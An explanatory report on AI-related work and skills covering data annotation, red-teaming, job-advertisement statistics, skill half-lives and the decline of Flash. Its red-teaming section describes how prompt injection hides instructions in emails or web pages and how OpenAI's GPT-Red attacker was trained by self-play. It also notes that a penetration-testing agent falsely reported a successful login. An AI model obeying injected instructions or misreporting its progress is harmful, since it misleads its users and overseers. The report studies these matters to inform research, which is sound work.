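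The business of expert training data has grown. Mercor began as a recruitment site for software engineers and moved into this work in 2024 and 2025. By October 2025 its revenue was running at $450 million a year, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. The size of the workforce is harder to judge. Scale advertises more than 700,000 graduates, but when it dropped 500 contractors in 2025, its spokesman put the total in the thousands. Most people on such lists are probably past sign-ups rather than current workers.

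Projects are short and often get worse as they go on. Longreads describes seven projects that the screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on, which would have lasted less than two weeks each if she had done them one after another. Katya, the content marketer, eventually found a project much like her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and she had to stump the model as well as write the rubric in the same amount of time. Another worker's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots to help her invent questions that chatbots couldn't answer, which the data companies strictly forbid.

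Falling pay doesn't necessarily mean a skill has lost value. On a project for Meta, about 5,000 people earned $21 an hour tagging the contents of Instagram videos. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same work for $16 an hour, and thousands accepted. A surplus of applicants explains the cut better than improvements in AI models do.

In other cases the models did catch up. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for questions that models got wrong. Late in 2025 the models started finding the right papers however obscure his questions were, and he went from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. The same happened to his colleagues, and the project ended. He knew as much linguistics as before, but he no longer knew where a model would fail, which was the AI-specific part of his skill.

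Work for experts can also stop and then resume. Dzieza writes that a developer typically finds that its model is weak in chemistry, pays for chemists, then pauses the work to see how the new data affects the model. It may then ask for more, restrict the work to organic chemists or switch to biology. A chemist who loses her project therefore can't tell whether the model has learned enough chemistry or the developer is still deciding.

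Even companies that supply experts are cutting jobs. In December 2026, Scale dismissed dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps leading developers improve their models, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. Scale said it was still investing in this business, but it had already been turning towards selling AI to other companies. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) links that change to Scale's choice of a new chief executive in July. The cuts may therefore reflect Scale's own position more than a fall in demand for experts.

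### How long did each kind of work last?

Nobody publishes a count of annotators by task, so the dates in this table are rough. The start date is when a well-known project or company began hiring for the work on a large scale. The decline date is when a cheaper automatic method was clearly working or companies began to cut jobs.

| Work | Mass hiring | Decline | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images and text | About 2008 | About 2023 | About 15 years |
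| Ranking answers, without special expertise | About 2022 | About 2025 | About 3 years |
| Writing ordinary model answers | About 2022 | 2023 to 2025 | 1 to 3 years |
| Writing expert rubrics | 2024 or 2025 | Not yet, except in some fields | At least 1 to 2 years |
| Building test tasks for agents | About 2025 | Not yet | At least 1 year |

The first figure could easily be half as large, since counting from the boom in self-driving cars instead of from ImageNet gives seven or eight years. The date of the decline is also uncertain, because thousands of people were still tagging videos for Meta in late 2025. The figure for ranking is weak evidence about the whole industry because it depends heavily on a change of plan at one company, xAI.

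Each new kind of annotation may last a shorter time than the one before, as the table suggests, but the comparison is biased toward short durations for recent work. Work that began in 2024 can't have lasted more than about two years by the end of 2026, so any recent work that has already declined must have declined quickly. Rubric writing could still last ten years. The linguist's experience suggests that work in a single field can run out after about a year, while the work as a whole continues in others.

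### Do annotators move up?

Annotators may not move to harder tasks as machines take over the easy ones, even when their employer looks for specialists among them. xAI tested its annotators to sort them by specialism, according to Entrepreneur, and then dismissed at least 500 people. Someone who already knew medicine or finance could have moved from general to specialist work, but the tests didn't help generalists acquire a specialism.

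Most people who do expert training come from outside annotation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A lawyer on $400 an hour is paid mainly for legal knowledge that took years to acquire, and someone labelling photographs in Nairobi doesn't learn American civil rights law from that work.

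Annotators also have trouble proving what they have learned. Confidentiality agreements often forbid them to name the client or describe a project in detail, so a year of excellent work may add only a vague line to a CV. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists inadequate training and dead-end jobs among the problems of data workers in the United States.

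Some annotators surely move up to expert work, especially those with degrees they weren't using, but no published study seems to have followed the same annotators from simple labelling to expert work, so the number is unknown. For those without the right profession, annotation experience may not help much. When the linguist's project ended, he had a master's degree and a year of practice at writing rubrics, but the new listings were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and he was still out of work five months later.

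## Have automated systems overtaken human red-teamers?

Automated systems now probably beat most people at finding failures in AI models, at least when researchers can define the failure precisely in advance. In the most striking comparison, an OpenAI attack model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human contestants in 13%, although those figures probably exaggerate the difference. There is much less evidence that software can decide which failures to look for or which ones matter.

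### Four parts of the job

Suppose a bank wants to test a chatbot before customers use it. Someone has to choose which failures to test for, such as the chatbot telling one customer another's balance, and someone has to look for ways to cause them. Someone also has to check any apparent success, because the chatbot may have invented the balance. Finally, the bank has to fix the fault, perhaps by training the model further or limiting its access to accounts, and test the chatbot again.

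Most comparisons of human and automated red-teamers cover only the search for failures, and even that is hard to score. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the attackers had different goals, rules or definitions of success. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

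The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, someone who makes eight attempts has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. A program that makes 472 attempts is almost certain to succeed, even if its attempts are no cleverer.

### Skill or persistence?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses attempts on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems by solving puzzles. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, and about 2% of the attempts worked. The about 5% of users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who did everything by hand.

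The automated users were still people, who wrote programs to send their attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones averaged eight, so much of the advantage may have come from persistence. This is hard to rule out because the researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used software to classify the rest. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure.

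The published results for each challenge imply that manual users would still have solved about 48% if they had attempted the same mix as automated users, so easier challenges don't explain the automated users' higher success rate. But people who write programs to attack AI systems may also be better at attacking them by hand. The automated group was also small, with only 347 user-challenge pairs. Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible and employed the researchers, also develops automated red-teaming tools, so it has an interest in the result.

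People did better in a test later that year. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences designed to protect language models. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants succeeded every time. However, more than 500 people entered the contest, and a success by any one of them counted for the whole group. The automated search missed failures that people could find, but the result doesn't show that a typical expert would have beaten it.

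### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to overcome this. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model deceptive instructions, often by hiding them in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

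GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other:

- Researchers created realistic scenarios in which an AI agent had an ordinary job to do. For each one, they specified what text the attacker could control and what would count as a successful attack.
- GPT-Red proposed an attack, saw how the agent responded and tried again.
- Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks. It rewarded the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original jobs, so a defender couldn't do well by refusing to do anything.
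- As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

Self-play works here, as it does for chess engines, because every attempt has a clear result. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of this kind, an amount few other organisations could afford.

By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. In one realistic test, it attacked an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including lowering the price of an expensive item.

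OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the system automated part of the work of fixing weaknesses as well as finding them. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and OpenAI found no loss in its ordinary abilities. Because OpenAI trained the model to resist this attacker, the low failure rate is weak evidence of how it would fare against a different one. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started with reported failure rates near zero.

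### Is 84% to 13% a fair comparison?

The human results came from a contest in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. A successful attack usually had to make the model do something harmful without revealing it in the reply to the user. OpenAI built its own copy of the contest and had GPT-Red attack one of the 13 models, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

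The 13% is hard to reconcile with the original results. Contestants broke 35% of the scenarios even for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI must have counted differently, perhaps by including scenarios from before GPT-5.1 joined the contest. If people had broken 35% of the scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate would have been 2.4 times theirs rather than 6.5 times.

The contestants also had less opportunity to find GPT-5.1's weaknesses. The model was added partway through and received fewer attempts than any other. Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, and they could switch to another at any time. GPT-Red had practised on many similar tasks, apparently against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts GPT-Red made in each scenario, and that number could affect the result as much as it may have on Crucible.

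The result also may not generalise. By July 2026, GPT-5.1 was several versions old, and OpenAI was measuring its own product. The test covered only prompt injection and compared GPT-Red with everyone who attacked GPT-5.1, rather than with the best human attackers. Skill in the contest was highly concentrated: Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with little change, and four of the five each came from a single person.

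GPT-Red is probably better than a typical contestant at this kind of attack, since the gap is large even with the higher human figure. Whether it beats the best specialists is unknown. OpenAI plans to use it alongside human and outside red-teamers.

### How long does an attack keep working?

Automated training can also make a red-teamer's existing knowledge obsolete very quickly. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The two models came out no more than about eight months apart, so the attack's success rate had a half-life of less than

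8 / log2(95/10) ≈ 8 / 3.25 ≈ 2.5 months

This is a single attack that OpenAI trained its models to resist, so other attacks may keep working for longer. OpenAI calls it a new type, but human contestants had already used a strategy with the same name in late 2025, for a slightly different purpose.

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and tried them again on various models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The real decline may be smaller, because contestants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

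More general knowledge seems to last longer. Two of the three most successful strategies in the contest were forms of persuasion that researchers had been discussing since at least 2024. Attacks that defeated Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, so knowing how to break the strongest model helped with the rest. Contestants also weren't running out of ideas, since successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

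### A direct contest in computer security

Companies have long hired penetration testers, who break into computer systems with permission to find weaknesses. This isn't an AI-specific skill, but it allows a more direct comparison because people and AI agents can attack the same system for the same length of time. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers scored each participant on the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws found, and counted only the first ten hours of the agents' work.

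The researchers tested two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. One used a mixture of AI models, and the other used only GPT-5. The rankings below include the ten professionals and the five agents that found anything.

| Participant | Rank | Valid reports | False reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 0 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
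| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 | 5 | $18 |
| All ten professionals | – | 69 | 2 | About $60 each |

In the study by Lin and colleagues, the agent that came second cost about as much as an average American penetration tester. The $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were wrong. The study's summary mentions the second place and the $18 price together, so readers could easily assume that they refer to the same agent.

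The cheap version still looks like good value on a simple calculation, at about $30 per valid report, compared with $66 for the other version and $87 for the professionals at $60 an hour. These figures leave out the time people would need to weed out false reports and the wages of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

Some of the agents' mistakes would have been obvious to a person looking at the screen. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the website had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because it had trouble with a graphical interface. But its use of text commands sometimes helped. It found a flaw in an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page.

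ARTEMIS seems to have had more trouble finding where to look than carrying out attacks. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, it found all four at least once. The software around a model also made a large difference. GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS and last when run in another program, so people who can build good tools for AI agents were still valuable.

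With only ten professionals, the exact rankings could easily be due to chance. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks rather than ten hours, and the university's staff knew about this one and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The models also date from 2025, so current agents probably make fewer mistakes and handle graphical interfaces better.

### Do people move to scoping and triage?

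Many practitioners expect automation to change red-teamers' work rather than eliminate it. They expect people to do more scoping (deciding what to test) and more triage (deciding which findings need attention).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, visited a red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Contestants used software to test a language model repeatedly and show that its failures weren't flukes, and a team of human judges spent the whole weekend assessing their reports. CSET (2024) concluded that such software can save a lot of tedious work but can't decide what kinds of failure to test for.

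Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a more recent agent from Dreadnode. One operator described the goals in ordinary language, and the agent carried out 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours. The article argues that the valuable human skill will be working out which of several hundred findings are real risks. One of the agent's creators said that skilled people still outperform it at long, complicated attacks and in areas with little history to learn from, but nobody has formally compared it with experts.

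Google's experience supports a somewhat different prediction. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), who leads Google's red teams, advises security teams to automate their exercises one piece at a time, then connect the pieces into an agent that can simulate a whole attack. He sees building this agent as people's main new task and doesn't say that they will move to triage. He also thinks that attacks could become automated very quickly.

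Most of this evidence is testimony from people who do red-teaming, sell tools for it or organise events. Experiments provide better evidence that findings need checking. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated system reported 26 attacks in three minutes, of which five were real. In two other setups, 43% and 12.5% of the reported attacks were real. At the first system's rate, a list of 232 findings would contain about 45 real ones. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can be fooled. Dreadnode's agent had a reported 85% success rate against Meta's model, but a single AI model carried out and judged the attacks.

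People may not have to do this checking for long. ARTEMIS already had a component that tried to reproduce each finding before reporting it. The share of its reports that were false was 45% with GPT-5 alone and 18% with the mixture of models. If better models continue to reduce false alarms, much of today's triage could disappear too. Deciding whether a real flaw matters to a particular company should be harder to automate, because it depends on facts such as what the system can access and how much harm the company will accept.

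None of these studies compares how well people and AI choose what to test. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to suggest goals for attackers in 2024, so people aren't needed for every idea. But its researchers still had to define the scenarios and the conditions for success before GPT-Red could start training. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies automated methods partly by how they are steered towards particular harms. A system could be very good at finding the failures described in its instructions and still miss an important one that nobody thought to include.

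*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, argues that contests are valuable because human attackers adapt to each defence, as real criminals do. It doesn't compare contestants with automated attackers, but developers' spending suggests that they also find contests valuable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest that OpenAI copied ran again five times between early 2026 and August, including once in the month after OpenAI announced GPT-Red. Several leading developers are now sponsoring a larger contest with substantial prizes. These contests don't necessarily reward unaided human skill, though, because contestants may use AI.

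### Vacancies and pay

If automation had already made human red-teamers much less useful, their pay might have started to fall, but reported pay is still rising. Orbyt Jobs' *AI Red Teamer Salary* (2026) puts median US base pay at $188,000, up from $177,000 in 2025 and $154,000 in 2023. The figures combine official statistics, visa applications, job advertisements and users' reports. They rise by a steady 6% to 7% every year, even though the job barely existed in 2023, which suggests that they are partly estimates based on similar jobs.

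Individual job advertisements offer less. In 2026 the security company 10a Labs advertised a full-time job at $100,000 to $120,000 (Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *AI Red Teamer, Cyber*). In late 2025 the same board listed a two-month contract with Trajectory Labs, at $50 to $80 an hour, to test unreleased products from a leading AI developer. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) advertised part-time work at about $35 to $45 an hour.

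The lowest-paid of the three jobs also looks the easiest to automate. Claru wanted someone to work through a list of known failure types, such as leaks of personal information, and record each result in a fixed format. Someone else had already chosen what to test for, and a safety team would handle the findings. An agent like Dreadnode's already does most of this work.

Employers still seem to value people who can find failures that others miss. After one large contest, the top ten contestants won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan, the company that ran it, and at the UK's AI Security Institute. But three job advertisements and a rough salary estimate aren't enough to tell whether the number of these jobs is rising or falling.

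## What do job advertisements and pay show about AI skills as a whole?

Much larger collections of advertisements, covering AI skills in general, show that employers mention AI more and more often and tend to offer higher pay when they do. But each figure combines many skills, so the total can grow while individual skills lose value. Very little data supports the popular claim that skills have a half-life of five years.

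### How researchers count AI jobs

Researchers usually count the advertisements that contain at least one term from a list. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, looks for terms such as "machine learning", "data science" and "large language models". It found such terms in 4.2% of US advertisements at the end of 2025. In Britain the figure was 9.4% by late June 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, puts the US share at only 2.5%, according to Gloat's *10 Key AI Workforce Trends In 2026*.

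Stanford's figure is low despite a long list of AI skills. The university works with Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from many websites, and the list in Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025) has more than 300 skills, including robotics and self-driving cars. Indeed's figure may be higher partly because "data science" covers a lot of ordinary statistical work, and partly because it describes the end of a year in which the share was rising. The two figures also come from different collections of advertisements. A narrow definition gives a far smaller number. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that in September 2024 jobs related to generative AI made up about 0.2% of the total on Indeed.

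The share of advertisements that mention AI also depends on how many jobs are advertised overall. In British marketing, Indeed's index of AI advertisements stood at 341 and its index of all advertisements at 52. If both started at 100, the number of advertisements mentioning AI grew 3.4-fold, while their share grew 6.6-fold. The rest of the increase in share came from employers advertising fewer marketing jobs.

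Some figures cover only technology jobs. In the United States, the share of technology job advertisements that mention AI rose from 5.8% to 21.9% in two years, according to HRD's *Despite worker upskilling, few employers hiring for AI skills*. The share also depends on which jobs count as technology jobs. Using Lightcast's data for 2024, the Atlanta Fed's *By Degree(s)* (2025) gives 12.3% for computer and mathematical jobs, while Lightcast itself gives 14.0% for information technology and computer science.

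Headlines about AI skills in job advertisements can also seem to conflict because they report shares of different totals. About 60% of Singapore's AI-related advertisements in 2025 were for jobs outside technology, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). In India, AI skills appear in 15.4% of technology job descriptions and 1.59% of others, according to The Pioneer's *AI skill demand rises over 17-fold in technology jobs, says report* (2026). Both patterns can hold in the same country because most jobs are outside technology. At India's rates, if a website had ten non-technology advertisements for every technology one, slightly more than half of its advertisements mentioning AI skills would be for non-technology jobs.

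Duplicate advertisements distort the share that mention AI if employers repost some jobs more than others. Suppose 40 of 1,000 vacancies mention AI, or 4%. If employers advertise those 40 three times each because they are hard to fill, and the other 960 twice each, then 120 of the 2,040 advertisements mention AI, or 5.9%. One vacancy can also produce several advertisements and no hire, which weakens Lightcast's reasoning that more than 80,000 workers must be using generative AI skills because more than 80,000 US advertisements listed them in 2024.

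Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, warn that employers sometimes mention AI in job advertisements as branding. A bakery chain's advertisement for a cashier, for example, would add to the count of advertisements mentioning AI if it promoted the chain's use of the technology. However, Lightcast points out that millions of people use AI at work although their job descriptions never mentioned it.

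### Which AI skills are rising and falling?

Indeed's US figures show demand shifting from one generation of AI skills to another. The share of job advertisements mentioning AI rose from mid-2020 to early 2022 because employers wanted people with older machine-learning skills. The share fell as demand for those skills fell, then began to rise again in mid-2023 because of generative AI. By the end of 2025 the share was at a record, but the number of AI advertisements was still perhaps a fifth below its 2022 peak. Technology companies were also cutting back on hiring in general during the earlier fall, so it doesn't prove that machine-learning skills had become obsolete.

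Word lists can go out of date too. Lightcast's 2025 list of generative AI skills left out Gemini and Claude but included Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini in early 2024. Anyone who kept using such a list would see demand for a product seem to disappear whenever its name changed.

A similar problem affects Lee, Yang and colleagues' *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change* (2026). They studied seven jobs, which account for only about 541,000 of the 15.3 million advertisements they started with from Singapore and the United States. Mentions of AI fell between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025 in several jobs in Singapore, including risk manager. They suggest that AI has become part of ordinary software, so employers no longer mention it. But they counted only the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so if an employer replaced "machine learning" with "generative AI", their count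 would show a fall in mentions of AI.

Popa and colleagues report the opposite trend, with mentions of prompt engineering rising sharply after 2021. They searched 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025, but they give figures only for a broad category of AI and data skills, not for prompt engineering. They combined 13 collections of advertisements, at least one of which covers a single year. Three contain only AI jobs, and two of those appear to be versions of the same collection. The mix of jobs therefore probably changed from year to year, which may account for the rise in the broad category. Mentions of every kind of skill fell at once in 2021, even per 1,000 advertisements, and this is hard to explain without such a change. In their summary, Popa and colleagues also report a decline in routine skills such as data entry, but in their detailed results they describe these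 skills as relatively stable.

The most direct report of falling demand comes from Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and published a study of hiring in October. It found that demand for basic AI skills, such as simple prompting, peaked in January 2026 and then fell 25%, according to Past the Bots' *From 'AI Literacy' to Hands-On AI Skills* (2026). Demand for hands-on skills, such as building tools and automating workflows, rose 51% between September 2025 and July 2026. If the fall in basic skills took the six months to July, its half-life is

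h = 6 / log2(1/0.75) ≈ 6 / 0.415 ≈ 14.5 months

January may be a misleading starting point, however. In a related analysis of four industries, Workday advises employers to check whether their hiring for AI literacy jumps when a new budget begins and then fades. If many companies hire this way, part of the fall is seasonal and demand may recover next January. Workday calls the findings of that analysis "early, directional signals". Demand for hands-on skills also began rising four months before demand for basic ones began falling, so the two percentages don't show how much demand moved from one to the other.

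The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Past the Bots, which helps people with their résumés, compares listing ChatGPT as a skill to listing Microsoft Office in 2012. On this view, employers stopped asking for basic prompting because they took it for granted. But they might have stopped because newer models needed less careful prompting, which would also reduce the number of advertisements.

LinkedIn's 2026 list of rising skills seems to show the opposite trend. CIO Dive reports growing interest in prompt engineering and data annotation, although the job title "prompt engineer" has become rarer and companies have laid off many annotators. LinkedIn also found that advertisements requiring AI literacy had increased by more than 70% in a year. This may be compatible with Workday's figures, because demand that grew by 70% and then fell by 25% would still be more than a quarter above its original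 level.

Australian employers were still asking for prompting skills in September 2026. Mentions of prompt engineering on the job site SEEK had risen 150%, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. On another Australian platform, AI-related advertisements grew sevenfold in a year but made up only 1.1% of new listings. SEEK's figures suggest that mentions of newer terms are growing faster than mentions of older ones. Over a year, mentions of generative AI rose 31%, while mentions of agentic AI almost tripled.

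### Do employers pay extra for AI skills?

Lightcast found that US job advertisements that listed at least one AI skill offered salaries 28% higher than the rest, a difference of about $18,000 a year. For advertisements that listed two or more, the difference was 43%. Gloat reports that the consulting firm PwC put the worldwide pay premium at 62% in 2026, up from 57% a year earlier.

A large part of such a premium can come from the kinds of job that mention AI. Suppose a website carries 100 advertisements for programmers at $120,000 and 900 for shop assistants at $40,000. AI appears in 14 of the programming advertisements and nine of the shop ones, but it makes no difference to pay in either job. The advertisements that mention AI still offer an average of about $89,000, almost 90% more than the $47,000 average for the rest.

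Comparing similar jobs removes part of this problem. Lightcast found premiums within individual fields such as sales and customer support, so the mix of occupations can't fully explain them. According to Learning News, the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs compared US advertisements while allowing for differences in role, seniority, industry and place.

Even then, a company that can afford to experiment with AI may pay all its staff well, including those who never use it. The people who learn AI skills early may also be unusually able or ambitious, and would have earned more anyway. Experience also affects pay. In India, The Pioneer reports, hiring for AI skills has grown fastest among people with 13 to 16 years of experience, who would normally earn more than beginners. A better test would follow the same workers before and after they learned a skill, or train a random selection of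 a company's staff and compare their later pay with that of the rest.

Advertised salaries are also an incomplete record of pay because many advertisements give no salary. Samples therefore shrink quickly when researchers study particular combinations of skills. In marketing and in science, Lightcast found a larger premium for one AI skill than for two or more, and it points to small samples when discussing this odd result.

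Even an accurate premium for AI skills as a whole wouldn't show how long any one skill keeps its value. Suppose each new AI skill adds 60% to pay in its first year, 30% in its second and nothing after that. If half the advertisements always ask for a first-year skill and half for a second-year one, the average premium stays at 45%, even though every skill loses its premium within two years. Individual skills could therefore be losing their value quickly even as PwC's figure rises. Researchers would have to follow the premium for a single skill, such as prompt engineering, from one year to the next to detect this.

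### Do skills have a half-life of five years?

The claim that skills lose about half their value every five years is older than ChatGPT. Later writers often credit it to *A New Culture of Learning*, a 2011 book by Douglas Thomas and John Seely Brown, but the book is an essay on education, not a study of how fast workers' skills lose value. The claim reached business readers through articles such as the World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017).

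In the same year, LinkedIn put the average "shelf life" of skills at less than five years, according to the training company Go1. A shelf life differs from a half-life because something past its shelf life may have no value left.

IBM helped to spread the claim in 2019. Its *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap* describes the half-life of skills as still shrinking. *Employers need to broaden strategies to close skills gap*, from SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, puts the half-life of professional skills at five years, or even less for technical skills, down from 10 to 15 years. SHRM attributes the findings to IBM's survey of more than 5,250 executives in 37 countries. Executives can report which skills they have trouble finding, but their opinions can't establish how fast skills lose value now, let alone how fast they did decades ago.

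The figure of two and a half years for technical skills is no better supported. Jorge Tamayo and colleagues helped to popularise it in a 2023 Harvard Business Review article, but they mentioned it in passing and applied it only to some technical fields. Lee and colleagues also write that the half-life of skills is getting shorter, but their data can't show this. They compare only two periods, which gives a single rate of change, and they would need at least three to show that the rate had increased.

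Job advertisements provide some measurements of change. Lightcast found that 32% of the skills in the average job changed in three years. Lee and colleagues identified the 25 most distinctive skills for each job and measured how many changed between two periods whose midpoints are three years apart. The table converts these results and Workday's into half-lives.

| Measure | Change | Time | Implied half-life |
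|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in the average job (Lightcast) | 32% | 3 years | 5.4 years |
| Most distinctive skills, United States (Lee and colleagues) | 34.2% | 3 years | 5.0 years |
| Most distinctive skills, Singapore (Lee and colleagues) | 38.6% | 3 years | 4.3 years |
| Demand for basic AI skills (Workday) | 25% | About 6 months | 1.2 years |

The first three results are close to five years, but they don't confirm the popular claim because they measure how quickly the list of skills in an advertisement changes, not how quickly a worker's knowledge loses its value. A skill that slips from 25th place to 26th counts as a change even if employers want it almost as much as before. The calculation also assumes that skills keep dropping off the list at the same rate, but some may stay on it for decades. Workday's result is for a single kind of skill, which can rise and fall much faster than the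 contents of a whole job.

David Deming and Kadeem Noray measured skill change more carefully in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020). For each occupation, they compared the share of US advertisements that asked for each skill in 2007 and in 2019, then added up the sizes of the increases and decreases. For example, if one skill rose from 10% of advertisements to 30%, another fell from 15% to zero and nothing else changed, the occupation would score 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Technical occupations changed especially fast. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover skills such as prompting a chatbot.

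Deming and Noray also studied pay. In their model, workers gain skills through experience while some of their existing skills become obsolete, so experience adds less to pay in fast-changing occupations. American graduates in computer science and engineering initially earn much more than most other graduates, but this advantage shrinks quickly. In an early version of the paper, it fell by more than half in the first decade of work, which implies a half-life of somewhat less than ten years. That is much longer than two and a half years, but the graduates' original skills may have lost value faster than their pay advantage did, because they kept learning at work. Many also moved to slower-changing occupations as they gained experience.

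## What happens to workers when a technical skill dies?

When demand for Adobe Flash programming collapsed after 2010, Flash developers' average hourly pay didn't fall, because many of them moved to other work and newcomers stayed away. This is the best-documented case of a technical skill dying. It is fairly encouraging for programmers who write prompts, but much less so for annotators, many of whom have nothing comparable to move to.

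### The end of Flash

Flash was a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and interactive web pages. Learning it took months or years, even for people who already knew another programming language. On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced in an open letter that iPhones and iPads would not support it. Google's Android phones later dropped it too.

*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks the decline of Flash on a large website where employers hire programmers for short projects. Employers tag each job with the skills it needs, and a digital punch clock records the hours worked. The number of Flash jobs fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, which implies a half-life of about two years.

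Even with so few jobs left, Flash jobs each attracted about as many applicants and paid about as well as jobs in PHP, a programming language that stayed popular. Soon after the letter, when the number of Flash jobs had hardly changed, more developers were already leaving Flash than entering it. Those who stayed became busier, with the average active Flash developer going from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60.

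A steady average can hide losses, for example if only the best-paid developers remained. Horton and Tambe therefore followed 1,397 people who had worked in Flash before the letter and compared them with 1,342 who had not but had similar pay, hours and experience. Across all their projects, the Flash developers' hourly pay did not fall relative to the other group's, but they worked about 10% fewer hours. The estimates imply a 20% drop in hours for someone who had worked only in Flash.

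MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) contrasts the steady hourly pay with the earnings losses of about 15% or more found in earlier studies of mass layoffs and plant closures. The contrast is weaker than it looks because earnings also depend on hours worked. A specialist who keeps the same rate but works 20% fewer hours earns 20% less on that website.

Among Flash developers, the third who had left school longest ago lost both pay and hours, while the youngest third gained slightly, if anything. Developers who also knew HTML5, the main successor to Flash, got more hours, and those who knew the general programming languages C++ or Java earned more per hour. Those who mostly knew other Adobe products lost hours.

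In 2017 Horton and Tambe also surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still on the website. About half said their Flash hours had fallen significantly, and about 30% said their wages had. The wage answers seem to conflict with the pay records, but the question was about "overall wages", which some people may have taken to mean their total income from Flash.

### Why pay held up

Workers benefit from a job partly by learning skills that help them earn more later. If a job teaches a skill that will soon be obsolete, it no longer offers this benefit, and the employer may have to offer higher pay to make up for it.

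Horton and Tambe show this with a model in which people work for two periods. A beginner in any skill produces a fraction y of an experienced worker's output and earns that fraction of the full rate. In the second period, she earns the full rate if she can stay with her skill. If demand for it has vanished, she has to start again as a beginner in another skill.

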